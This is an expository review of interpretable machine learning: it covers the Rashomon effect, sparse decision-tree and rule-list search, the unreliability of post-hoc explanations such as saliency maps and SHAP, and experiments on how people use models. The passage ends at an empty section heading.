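To measure the gain in a controlled experiment, researchers could give several teams the same raw records, allow some to use only interpretable models and the others to use black boxes with post-hoc explanations, and score every team on records from a later period. None of the comparisons above was set up this way.

Even that experiment would not capture the benefit of some of the most valuable repairs. For example, deleting the asthma term from the pneumonia model would probably lower its AUC. The benefit would appear only if hospitals used the predictions to decide whom to admit and researchers then counted deaths.

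## Why should a simple and accurate model exist?

On many yes-or-no predictions about people, interpretable models are nearly as accurate as the best black boxes. That might only reflect which datasets researchers test, but Rudin has a mathematical argument for expecting it. The argument starts from two claims that the statistician Leo Breiman (2001) made in *Statistical Modeling*. The first is that many different models usually fit the same data about equally well. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which four witnesses give different accounts of the same crime. The second, which he called the Occam dilemma, is that accurate models generally have to be complicated.

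To illustrate the Rashomon effect, Breiman imagined choosing five variables out of 30 for a linear equation. There are about 140,000 ways to choose them, and usually many of the resulting equations have errors within 1% of the lowest. Each gives a different picture of which variables matter. Breiman also found that removing a random 2% or 3% of the data could produce a quite different decision tree with almost the same test error.

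For the Occam dilemma, he compared single decision trees with random forests, which take a vote among many trees. These are some of the error rates:

| Data | Single tree | Forest |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 25.3% | 24.2% |
| Breast cancer | 5.9% | 2.9% |
| Letters of the alphabet | 12.4% | 3.4% |
| Handwritten digits | 17.1% | 6.2% |

Breiman gave trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and forests an F and an A+.

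Rudin argued in 2025 that the Rashomon effect removes the Occam dilemma, because if a great many models are about equally accurate, some of them are probably simple. Rudin also thinks Breiman tested the wrong simple models. Breiman's trees came from CART, a 1984 program that adds one split at a time and never revises earlier ones, so it may have missed a better tree. Bruce Hoadley, who built credit scores at Fair Isaac (now FICO), told Breiman at the time that his interpretable scorecard had slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights. Breiman considered this an exception.

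### Packing simple models into a set of good ones

The Rashomon set contains every model in a class F whose error is within a margin θ of the lowest:

R = { f in F : error(f) ≤ lowest error in F + θ }

If F is the set of all decision trees of depth four, the best tree in F has an error of 30%, and θ is 0.01, then R contains every tree in F with an error of up to 31%. The Rashomon ratio is the size of R divided by the size of F, or the fraction of models in F that are good. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019) introduced the ratio in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* and used it to study when simple models exist.

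Suppose a class has 100,000 models and 1% of them are good. If somebody draws 526 models at random and calls those the simple ones, the chance that none is good is 0.99⁵²⁶, or about 0.5%. Real classes of simple models aren't random draws, so Semenova and colleagues also give an argument based on distance:

1. Choose a measure of how far apart two models are, such as the share of people for whom their predictions differ.
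2. Assume that every good complex model has a simple model within some distance δ.
3. Fit as many separate balls of radius δ as possible inside the Rashomon set. Each ball consists of all the models within δ of a good complex model at its centre.
4. By the assumption, every ball contains a simple model. That model is good, because the whole ball lies inside the Rashomon set. No simple model is in two balls, because the balls don't overlap.

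A Rashomon set with room for k balls therefore contains at least k simple models. The proof also assumes that similar models have similar errors, since otherwise an accurate model could be surrounded by inaccurate ones.

The argument depends mostly on the assumption in step 2. Two models that disagree about 2% of people can't differ in error by more than two percentage points. So a rule list that agrees with the best black box on 98% of people is within two points of the best error, even if few other good models exist. A large Rashomon set matters because looser agreement can then be enough. Two models that disagree about 10% of people still have the same error if each is correct for half of that 10%, which is most likely when those people's outcomes are close to a coin toss.

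Rudin and colleagues call the closeness assumption reasonable because shallow trees can approximate deeper ones and any set of boosted trees is equivalent to a single deeper tree. But that single tree may be far too big to read. A tree with N leaves approximates a function with N constant pieces, and Semenova and colleagues list a standard bound on the error of such approximations for smooth functions. The bound shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/d), where d is the number of features. With ten features, halving the bound takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as many leaves. Real risks may depend mainly on a few features and so need far fewer leaves, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that. Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that most of their conditions are hard to verify in practice.

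In these proofs, "simple" also has the technical meaning of belonging to a smaller or less flexible class of models, such as polynomials of a lower degree. A tree of depth nine is simpler than a tree of depth ten, but nobody could read either if all the branches were full. The theorem guarantees a readable model only if readable models are close to the good complex ones. This condition is harder to meet when a model must be a short list of whole-number points, because such models are much farther apart than models with unrestricted weights.

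### What 52 datasets showed

Semenova and colleagues looked for the predicted pattern in 52 public datasets. On the 38 classification datasets, they ran five algorithms, from logistic regression to boosted trees. They estimated the Rashomon ratio separately by sampling decision trees of depth seven, with θ set at 5%. Wherever the ratio was large, the five algorithms performed within about five percentage points of one another and did nearly as well on new data as on the training data.

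Five points is a generous margin that can include differences a bank or hospital would care about. Even the ratios described as large are tiny, around 10⁻³⁷%. If simple models were scattered at random, a class would need more than 10³⁹ of them to have a good chance of including an accurate one. The random-draw calculation therefore can't explain why simple models did well on these datasets. The simple models must be much better placed than random ones, as the closeness assumption requires.

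Similar results from several algorithms are only a hint that the Rashomon set is large, because on some datasets the algorithms performed similarly although the measured Rashomon ratio was small. But running standard algorithms takes little compute, and Rudin and colleagues recommend doing so before deciding whether to attempt the harder search for a sparse interpretable model.

On all 52 datasets, Semenova and colleagues also tried increasingly flexible classes, using deeper trees or higher-degree polynomials. Typically, the lowest error fell at first while the ratio stayed about the same or grew. The error then levelled off and the ratio dropped. They suggest choosing the class at the bend, where extra flexibility stops reducing the error.

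### From noisy outcomes to simpler models

In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) attribute the large Rashomon sets of many datasets to randomness in the outcomes. For example, whether someone is arrested may depend on whether they happen to find a job.

1. Noise makes a model's error harder to estimate. If a model is wrong about 10% of people, the variance of its mistakes is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. If a random 20% of the outcomes then flip, the model is wrong 26% of the time and the variance rises to 0.19.
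2. Higher variance allows a wider gap between a model's error on the training data and its error on new cases.
3. Analysts notice this gap when they test on held-out data, and choose a simpler class of models. When Semenova and colleagues added noise to four datasets, the tree depth that did best in such tests fell.
4. A larger fraction of the simpler class is good. Semenova and colleagues found this on 19 datasets. They also proved it for trees, assuming that every leaf of a good tree is right clearly more often than wrong and that some features are useless without the others. Under these assumptions, allowing one more level of splits adds bad trees faster than good ones.

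An even simpler class may then also contain a good model, by the packing argument. In a more direct test on 12 datasets, flipping up to 25% of the outcomes tended to increase the number of good trees.

Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that the link between noise and larger Rashomon sets rests mostly on experiments. In step 3, an analyst might also simplify only from 500 boosted trees to 200, which is still a black box. Step 4 compares simple models only with the best model in their own class, so it doesn't show that they match a complex one. And analysts can respond to noise by averaging models instead of simplifying them. Breiman cites a study in which an average of many four-variable regressions was significantly more accurate than a single one at predicting whether chemicals were toxic. Having many good models can therefore also be a reason to combine them into a black box, although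 the small gaps on credit and medical data suggest that combining them often helps only slightly.

The argument is much weaker for tasks with almost no noise, such as recognising objects in images. In Rudin's example, a picture containing a chair always contains a chair. A more complicated model can keep improving on such a task without fitting random errors, so noise gives the analyst no reason to choose a simpler one. If a complicated rule determines the labels exactly, the Rashomon set can be extremely small. Breiman's results fit this account, since the forest was more accurate than the tree by one point on diabetes and by eleven on handwritten digits. Rudin and colleagues make one exception for the MNIST collection of handwritten digits, because they say its classes are so distinct that almost any method does well.

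It is also hard to know how noisy a problem is. Poor accuracy may mean that the outcome is random, or that nobody has found the right model yet. The best black boxes now predict the Polish bankruptcies almost perfectly, even though bankruptcy sounds like a noisy outcome.

### Searching for the simple model

An existence proof doesn't produce a model. To find one, programs minimise

error + λ × size

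where size is the number of rules in a list or leaves in a tree. If λ is 0.01, an extra rule has to reduce the error by more than one percentage point to be worth adding. On the 6,907 Broward County records, that means correcting at least 70 mistakes. A tree with four leaves and an error of 34% scores 0.38, so it beats a tree with seven leaves and an error of 32%, which scores 0.39.

CART can miss the best tree because it evaluates each split on its own. Suppose the risk is high when exactly one of two conditions holds. Splitting on either condition alone may not help, so CART can miss the useful combination. Checking every tree would avoid this, but even 20 yes-or-no features allow about 8.4 × 10¹⁸ trees of depth four, according to a calculation cited in *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026).

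CORELS, which produced the Broward County rule list, avoids most of the search by ruling out many lists at once. It builds each list from the top, and later rules can't change the prediction for anyone an earlier rule has already covered. Suppose the first four rules of a list misclassify 30% of all defendants. With the 0.04 penalty for four rules, any list that starts with them must score at least 0.30 + 0.04 = 0.34. If CORELS has already found a complete list that scores 0.33, it can discard all of those lists without evaluating them. With shortcuts like this, it found the best list for Broward County in under a minute.

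GOSDT, the program behind the seven-leaf credit tree, uses similar reasoning for trees. With 1,000 people and a λ of 0.01, each leaf adds the same penalty as ten mistakes, so splitting a leaf with only nine mistakes cannot improve the tree's score. Splitting by age and then by priors produces the same groups as splitting in the reverse order, so GOSDT saves its result for each group and solves it only once. To shorten the search further, it can take its candidate cut-offs from boosted trees, which are a black-box model.

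Like RiskSLIM, these exact searches prove that their result is the best of its form on the training data. That proof can also count against Rudin's position. If the best possible small tree is much less accurate than a black box, the cause is the limit on the tree's form and not a poor search, which could not be ruled out with CART.

TreeFARMS lists every tree whose score is within a chosen margin of the best. It discards a partial tree only if every way of completing it would fall outside the margin. Rudin and colleagues show a browsable display of the 1,365 best trees for the COMPAS data. An analyst can then remove any trees that treat age as oddly as the Broward County rule list did, and see whether doing so reduces accuracy.

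Finding the best tree is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast on every problem, and probably none exists. Even so, newer programs can handle much larger problems than earlier ones. On a credit dataset with 225 yes-or-no features, TreeFARMS ran out of time or memory, while the exact method of *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025), which lists trees from best to worst, took 18 hours. PRAXIS, the program by Heile and colleagues, took 26 seconds. It quickly estimates how good a tree could become after each split and drops the split if the estimate is too poor. It can therefore miss good trees, but where an exact list was available for comparison, it found at least 98% of them on average.

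These comparisons used trees with at most five levels and features already converted into yes-or-no questions, such as whether someone is under 25. In *ArborEnum* (2026), Heile, McTavish and colleagues search directly over numerical features and find that searching only a coarse set of cut-offs can miss many good trees and even important features.

### Choice or arbitrariness?

Rudin and colleagues see the abundance of good models as an opportunity. An agency can pick the one that is fairest by its chosen measure, or that fits what its experts know, with little or no loss of accuracy. But *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?* (2026) notes that the same facts about a person can lead to opposite classifications depending on which near-optimal model someone chooses, and that people see such arbitrariness as unfair.

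How often this happens depends on whether the models make the same mistakes. Suppose two models each misjudge 300 of 1,000 defendants. They disagree about only 40 people if they share 280 of those mistakes, but about 600 if they share none. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) finds that arbitrariness depends on this overlap as well as on the number of good models, so it can be far less severe than worst-case calculations suggest.

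When Semenova and colleagues added noise, the average disagreement between good models rose on most of the datasets. The conditions that make an accurate simple model likely to exist therefore also tend to make good models disagree about individuals, which makes that disagreement harder to dismiss.

The reasons people receive can differ as well. On the FICO credit data, Rudin and colleagues scrambled one feature at a time and measured how much each model's error increased:

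| Model | External risk score | Recent credit inquiries | Share of credit limit in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 18% | 1% | 3% |
| Logistic regression | 2% | 2% | 23% |
| Two-layer additive model | 1% | 8% | 0% |

The last two models are both readable and about equally accurate. But if two lenders each used one, a rejected applicant might hear from the first that she uses too much of her credit limit and from the second that she has made too many recent inquiries. Each reason would be faithful to that lender's model without showing that the feature causes defaults, and acting on one lender's reason might not help with the other. This was Breiman's original worry about drawing conclusions from a single simple model.

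Switching to a black box doesn't remove the arbitrariness. *Revisiting Rashomon* (2021) argues that the effect is stronger in more flexible families of models, and Rudin and colleagues cite evidence that changing only the random training seed can greatly change a large model's behavior. With small trees, an agency can at least measure the problem. If 1,300 of 1,365 good trees predict arrest for a defendant, the choice of tree hardly matters for him. If only 700 do, the court has a reason to give the prediction little weight. An agency that can see all the good models could also pick the one that suits its own interests, so it would need to publish its selection criteria first.

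Disagreement between models affects people only if it changes what officials decide. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), which reports a field experiment in college admissions, notes that earlier research had rarely tested whether it does.

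## Are post-hoc explanations unreliable?

Nobody needs to explain a black box when an accurate, readable model exists. Rudin also argues that post-hoc explanations are a poor basis for high-stakes decisions, however well the black box predicts, because they "must be wrong."

### Must an explanation be wrong?

If a simple explanation matched everything a black box computes, people could make predictions with the explanation and would not need the black box. So if anyone still needs the black box, the explanation must differ from it somewhere.

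This reasoning holds for an explanation meant to describe the whole model, such as a global surrogate. But an explanation can also differ from a model by covering less of it. Suppose a black box predicts arrest for the 22-year-old with two prior offences, and someone establishes that it does the same for every 22-year-old man with two or more priors, whatever else is in his record. That statement is true even though it leaves out nearly all of the model. The argument therefore shows only that a readable explanation of an unreadable model is either incomplete or wrong somewhere.

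Rudin more or less concedes this, since the article's next criticism is that a correct explanation can leave out too much to make sense. Rudin also proposes calling most explanations "summaries of predictions" or "trends". Either term would suit ProPublica's regression, which showed how COMPAS scores varied with race but not how COMPAS calculated them.

### What 90% fidelity is worth

Rudin argues that if a surrogate model disagrees with the black box 10% of the time, users can't trust the surrogate's explanations, and so can't trust the black box either.

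Suppose a surrogate matches the black box on 900 of 1,000 defendants. Anyone with both sets of outputs can easily identify the other 100 and withhold their explanations. The 900 matches are more worrying, because the surrogate may have reached the same prediction for a different reason, as in the earlier example with four defendants. So even when fidelity is 90%, the share of correct reasons could be much lower.

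Nor do bad explanations make the black box itself untrustworthy, because a hospital can still test its predictions on later patients.

### Maps that ignore the network

Only experiments can show how often explanations go wrong in practice. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reasoned that a map of what a network has learned should change if the network loses what it learned. They replaced the weights of a classifier trained on a large collection of photographs with random numbers, layer by layer, from the output back to the input. After each step they redrew the saliency map and compared it with the original. They repeated the test on smaller networks that recognised handwritten digits or items of clothing.

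In a second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a network could only memorise them. The network learned over 95% of the shuffled labels but did no better than chance on new images. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

The plain gradient map that Simonyan and colleagues introduced changed substantially in both tests, as did GradCAM, which uses gradients from one of the network's last layers. But Guided Backprop, which discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, produced almost the same map when the weights were random. Guided GradCAM, which combines GradCAM and Guided Backprop, failed in the same way.

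Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. It adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, then multiplies them by the difference between the two images. After several layers had lost their trained weights, the map still showed the outline of a bird. But the signs of the pixel values, which indicate whether a pixel counts for or against the class, were no longer related to the original ones.

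The outline survives because the method multiplies the gradient by the pixel values. In a picture of a handwritten digit, the background pixels are zero, so the product there is zero whatever the gradient is. Even random gradients therefore produce a map in the shape of the digit.

A network's filters can also make edges appear on the map. Adebayo and colleagues analyse a single-layer network that slides a 3×3 filter over the image and adds up the positive results. A pixel's gradient depends only on which of the filter positions around it gave a positive result. This pattern stays the same across a patch of clear sky but changes along the edge of a wing, so the gradient changes there too and the edge shows up on the map. An edge detector, which involves no network, produces very similar pictures. Someone who sees a neat outline of a bird may conclude that the network recognised the bird,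 when the outline came from the photograph.

These are faults of particular methods, and other methods avoid them. *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) reports saliency maps that change as the network's weights are randomized. The maps also pass a harder test, in which researchers delete the pixels a map marks as important and train new classifiers on what is left. Accuracy fell steeply, as it should if those pixels mattered. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) finds that the maps of its own image classifier also change greatly when the weights are random. Passing the weight test is only weak evidence that a map is accurate, though, since a map can depend on the network and still misdescribe it.

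Even an accurate saliency map may not explain a decision, because it doesn't show how the network uses the pixels it marks. Rudin prints two maps for one photograph of a husky, one showing the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute". They look essentially the same, so neither explains why the network would choose the dog. One example doesn't establish how common the problem is, but a user can check for it by comparing maps for several classes.

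### Methods that disagree

In interviews for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022), 21 of 25 data scientists said they had often seen explanation methods disagree about the same prediction. They mostly meant that the methods picked different top features, ranked them differently or gave them opposite signs.

Krishna and colleagues measured how much six explanation methods, including LIME and SHAP, disagreed on four datasets. For a neural network trained on COMPAS data with seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for several defendants. For a network that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs placed fewer than 10% of the top 11 words in the same position. LIME and SHAP agreed closely on photographs divided into patches, with a rank correlation of 0.90. But Integrated Gradients and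 SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps over noisy copies of a picture, had a correlation of 0.001 when compared pixel by pixel.

Two methods can disagree without either being wrong. Suppose a model's score is

3 × priors + months unemployed

and the average defendant has two priors and one month of unemployment. A man with one prior and six months of unemployment scores 9, while the average is 7.

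| Method | Priors | Months unemployed |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | +3 | +1 |
| SHAP | −3 | +5 |

The methods disagree about which feature matters most and about whether priors count for or against him, but both are correct. The gradient measures the effect of a change, and another prior would add 3 to his score. SHAP compares him with the average, and having one prior fewer takes 3 off. The model in this example is fully readable, so the disagreement comes from treating "importance" as a single quantity. Krishna and colleagues also found disagreement on logistic regression, although it was often stronger on neural networks.

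People rarely resolve such conflicts by asking what each method measures. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned a method's theory or how recent it was, and another third were that one explanation fitted their intuition better. Choosing by intuition is risky when the aim is to find errors, because it would favour an explanation that hid a surprising pattern like the asthma effect. Of the 14 participants who had encountered disagreements at work, 12 relied on personal rules of thumb or had no way to resolve them.

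*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that post-hoc explanation methods agree more. Users would then see fewer conflicting explanations, but agreement between the methods wouldn't establish that their explanation is right.

### Shortcuts nobody was looking for

Developers also use explanations to check whether a network relies on a shortcut. Ribeiro and colleagues, for example, used LIME to show that a classifier recognised wolves by the snow behind them. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether this check works when the user doesn't know what the shortcut is.

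Researchers pasted a hospital tag onto the hand X-rays of all the children in one age group, then trained a network to estimate bone age. Other networks learned to use stripes or a blurred background as a shortcut. The researchers counted a network as flawed if it switched to the class associated with its shortcut more than 85% of the time when they added the shortcut to another picture. Sound networks did so less than 10% of the time.

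Saliency maps of the flawed network highlighted the tag when it was in the picture. The four methods scored between 0.65 and 0.81 for similarity to an ideal map that marks only the tag. But maps of a sound network, which ignored the tag, scored between 0.46 and 0.61, so a highlighted tag is weak evidence that the network uses it. None of the methods revealed the blur well, even when the researchers tested for it directly.

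If none of the pictures contains the tag, the user can only notice that the maps look odd. For three of the four methods, the maps of flawed and sound networks were only weakly similar on such pictures, so comparing them could reveal a problem. But a developer who has only the flawed network can't make that comparison, and an odd map doesn't show that a hospital tag is the cause.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, to rate from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The median rating of a flawed classifier was 4 without explanations and 3, the neutral midpoint, with any of three kinds of explanation. The median fell to 2 only among people who had been warned about shortcuts and were using TCAV, a method that tests whether a network depends on a concept the user names. They conclude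 that none of the explanations was effective without a warning. That seems slightly too harsh, since the explanations did make people more doubtful.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic and argues that some post-hoc explanations may detect unknown shortcuts. The readable pneumonia model's charts could also reveal shortcuts that nobody suspected, but there would be no chart for background blur. The X-ray study didn't include an interpretable image classifier, so it can't show whether one would have done better.

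### What the impossibility theorem rules out

The experiments so far tested individual methods. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a limit for every attribution method with two properties:

- Completeness: the attributions for a case add up to the difference between the model's output for that case and its average output over some reference cases.
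- Linearity: if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. The theorem also assumes that the model comes from a class rich enough to include models that behave in any given way near the case and follow a few straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of a reasonable size meet this condition. Some of the reference cases must also lie outside the neighbourhood of the case.

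The theorem concerns what happens when a feature changes slightly. Suppose a lender's model uses only income and gives an applicant who earns £30,000 a score of 0.5. She wants to know whether earning a little more would raise her score. In one possible model the score rises with income around £30,000, and in another it falls. If both models have an average score of 0.4, completeness forces SHAP to give income +0.1 in both cases, so she can't tell from the SHAP value whether earning more would help. Such a pair always exists in a rich class of models, because a model's scores at incomes far from £30,000 can be changed until its average is 0.4.

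For anyone who tries to answer from the attributions alone, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Specificity is the chance of a right answer when the score rises, and sensitivity is the chance of a right answer when it falls, each for the model that is hardest to judge. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, and always answering "rises" gives a specificity of 1 and a sensitivity of 0. No way of reading the attributions is guaranteed to do better than such guessing. "No better than guessing" refers to questions about nearby changes, in the worst case over all possible models. It doesn't mean that the model predicts badly or that the +0.1 is false.

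The worst case might be rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. They used explanation methods to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing in almost every test. On tabular data, LIME and gradients sometimes did much better, but nobody could have known in advance when. On images, no method did much better than guessing.

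Their alternative is to change the feature, run the model and see what happens. If there is a known limit L on how fast the output can change, n random trials detect a sensitive feature with a probability of

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

where ε is the smallest change in output worth detecting and δ is how far the feature may move. With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, each trial has a 40% chance of success, so five trials give 92%. The cost grows exponentially when several features can change together. For ten pixels, a detection rate of over 90% takes roughly 20,000 runs.

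Running the model repeatedly is also a post-hoc procedure, so the theorem is an argument against using SHAP for this kind of question, not against studying black boxes from outside. But running the model requires access to it, which secrecy can prevent.

### When a local explanation is informative

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, ask whether an explanation of one prediction narrows down what the model could be. They take all the models a person considers possible that make the observed prediction, and compare them with the subset that the explanation also fits. The explanation is informative if the subset is less flexible, measured by how well its models can fit random labels.

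| Explanation | Informative for arbitrarily complicated models? | Informative for simple enough models? |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | No | Yes |
| SHAP | No | Yes |
| Counterfactual: some case with a different result | No | Yes |
| Counterfactual: the nearest such case | Yes | Yes |
| Rule with exceptions around the case | No | Yes |
| Rule without exceptions around the case | Yes | Yes |

How simple the model must be depends on the explanation. For SHAP, a decision tree with a known limit on its depth is simple enough. A tree of unlimited depth can have leaves so small that knowing one person's SHAP values hardly narrows down its predictions for anyone else.

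SHAP can be uninformative even when it is exactly right. For a GAM, it gives the height of each curve at the person's values, relative to the average. Günther and colleagues prove that these heights are uninformative if the curves can have any shape. The GAM's charts, by contrast, show the whole curves.

Despite the paper's title, two kinds of explanation in the table remain informative however complicated the model is. One is a rule without exceptions, like the one above about 22-year-old men with two or more priors. The other is the nearest counterfactual, which guarantees that no smaller change would alter the result. Both are incomplete, but they describe a whole region around the case. However, programs in practical use search for some nearby case with a different result, without guaranteeing that it is the nearest. Günther and colleagues suggest that developers could also make explanations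 informative by guaranteeing that the model is simple, or that an explanation stays nearly the same within a stated distance of the case.

The negative results concern what someone can deduce from an explanation when almost any model is possible. Real networks may be much smoother than this assumption allows for, and Günther and colleagues note that image classifiers can have low curvature and still be accurate. Their definition of an informative explanation also doesn't measure how much it reveals, so an explanation could meet the definition and still be of little use. But the limit would apply even to perfect software, so it is a problem for explaining single predictions in general. It also applies when developers are honest, whereas other research has found that dishonest developers can make explanations hide what a model uses.

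### The cost of a guarantee

To guarantee that a rule has no exceptions, one must check that no combination of values for the features it omits can change the prediction. In *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, Bassan and colleagues (2024) study how hard it is to compute explanations with this guarantee. They call a set of features sufficient if fixing their values determines the prediction, whatever the values of the other features.

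Suppose a model adds 4, 2 and 1 points for three facts and predicts arrest at 4 or more. If the first fact is true of a man, that fact alone is sufficient to guarantee the prediction. In a weighted sum like this, it is easy to find the smallest sufficient set of facts for one person by fixing facts one at a time, starting with those that could do most to reverse the prediction, until the rest can't reverse it. Bassan and colleagues show that finding the smallest set that is sufficient for everybody is harder, even in linear models.

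Some questions about a readable model can therefore be hard to answer too. *Additive Models Explained* (2025) applies the same kind of analysis to additive models such as GAMs, and *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) applies it to models that combine many smaller ones. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham have studied the computational limits on reverse-engineering neural networks. But hardness results usually describe how the required computation grows in the worst case. Finding the best decision tree is also hard in this sense, but programs still do it for many datasets of practical size, so a guarantee may take a lot of computation and still be feasible.

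Even a complete and faithful explanation would describe only the model. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, point out that accuracy tests compare predictions with outcomes and faithfulness tests compare the explanation with the model, so neither checks whether the model works the way the disease does. If a faithful explanation had revealed the asthma pattern in the pneumonia network, doctors would still have had to work out its cause, as they did with the readable model.

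## Do people decide better with interpretable models or with explanations?

Part of Rudin's argument is that someone who can follow a model's calculation is better at catching its errors and adding facts it leaves out. Experiments so far give this claim little support. People can predict what a small, readable model will do, but this hasn't improved their decisions. Explanations of black-box models improved decisions in some trials and made little difference in others.

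### Understanding a model and using it well

The experiments measure different things that are easy to confuse. Suppose a judge uses the Broward County rule list on a 22-year-old woman with two prior offences. The judge may be able to predict the list's output, and may trust it, but can still fail to notice that its prediction would have been more lenient if she were 20, or make the wrong decision about whether to release her.

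Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, found that people's results on proxy tasks, such as guessing what an AI will output, did not predict how well they made real decisions with its help. Their opinions of the system did not predict this either.

### Apartments with too many bathrooms

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 members of the public. Participants estimated the sale prices of apartments in New York with help from a linear model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment and the same predictions. Some people also saw the model's formula, which used either all eight facts or only two:

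price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

People who saw this short formula were much better at guessing what the model would predict. The test statistics from the first experiment imply an advantage of about 0.9 standard deviations. But on ordinary apartments, people who saw the formula followed the model no more closely than people who saw an eight-feature model as a black box. Both groups would have been more accurate if they had copied the model's predictions.

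To test whether people would catch a serious error, the researchers made up an apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The formula values it at $1,516,000 because it adds $350,000 per bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. People who could see the formula corrected this price less than people who couldn't. The difference was about a fifth of a standard deviation in the first experiment and a third in a repeat with lower prices. The short formula also priced a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms at $1,190,000, though it had sold for $649,000. People with no model made the best estimates for that apartment.

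Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the formula distracted people from the apartment's unusual features. In the third experiment, participants wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and those who saw the formula no longer did worse. In the fourth, people who saw the formula did worse again, but the difference essentially disappeared among those who read a message pointing out the odd combination of bedrooms and bathrooms.

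The researchers designed the odd apartments by reading the formula and noticing how much a bathroom added to the predicted price, which they say would have been harder with a black box. So the readable model helped people looking for a fault, but not people trying to price an apartment. That fits the pneumonia case, where researchers found the asthma rule before any doctor used the model.

These experiments are a limited test of Rudin's argument. The participants weren't experts, and none of them saw a post-hoc explanation. The model was always a linear regression, even in the "black box" condition, which only hid the formula. Trained users might do better with a short rule list.

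### Are interpretable models easier to understand?

Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022) tested both interpretable models and post-hoc explanations in *It's Just Not That Simple*. They recruited 168 people who worked in schools and 168 who worked in property. The models predicted whether a student would fail or whether a house would sell for at least $645,000. Each participant used two models. One was interpretable, either a decision tree shown with its diagram or a linear regression shown with its formula. The other was a random forest, with or without a SHAP chart as a post-hoc explanation. Participants had to predict how each model would classify a particular student or house, and say which feature was most important to the model overall.

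Neither task showed a significant difference between interpretable models and black boxes, with p-values from 0.09 to 0.30. Both groups rated the interpretable models as more confusing.

Within these averages, results differed between individual models. For houses, people predicted the tree's output significantly better than that of the regression or the unexplained forest. They did best with the forest and its SHAP chart, but not significantly better than with the tree. People did worst with the tree on the question about the most important feature. Of the 76 people who answered it for the housing tree, 30 chose the living area, 24 the size above ground and 20 the house's grade, so at most 39% were right. Many seem to have picked whatever was at the top of the diagram or at the end of a branch. With the SHAP chart, 75 of 88 people chose the grade.

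That question was a poor test of whether people can follow a model, because the instructions had already ranked the features by importance. People with a black box could take the answer from that ranking, while people with a tree also had a diagram to distract them. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that some participants misread the question and named the feature that mattered most for that particular house. Each person also answered only one question of each type per model, and a non-significant difference doesn't show that the two kinds of model are equally easy to understand. Still, the results are evidence against assuming that people will understand a model because its form is simple. Someone using a decision tree may need to learn that the top split isn't always the most important one.

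### Explanations that people like

*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) cites an experiment by Malin Eiband and colleagues on placebo explanations, which look like reasons but give no insight into the recommendation. An example would be "You scored high because the program calculated a high score." People reported similar levels of trust whether they got placebo explanations or real ones, so reported trust is weak evidence that an explanation is any good.

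In *Are Explanations Helpful?*, Wang and Yin (2021) tested whether explanations help people understand a model, recognise when it is uncertain, and trust it more when it is right than when it is wrong. They ran randomised experiments with four kinds of post-hoc explanation on two tasks, predicting whether a defendant would reoffend and predicting the type of forest on a piece of land. Some explanations helped people predict how the model's output would change with its input. But the results depended heavily on the task, and in the forest task, whose subject most people know little about, many explanations achieved none of the three aims.

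Doctors' preferences may not be a better guide. Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, interviewed 15 German heart specialists and other cardiovascular staff about a prototype that warns of worsening heart failure. Most preferred SHAP because its chart was easy to read. The participants found anchors, rules stating conditions under which the prediction stays the same, too superficial. Yet such a rule without exceptions can be informative where SHAP values are not. The interviews show which explanations clinicians would be willing to look at, which matters for adoption, but nobody measured whether the explanations improved their decisions.

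### The same predictions with and without heatmaps

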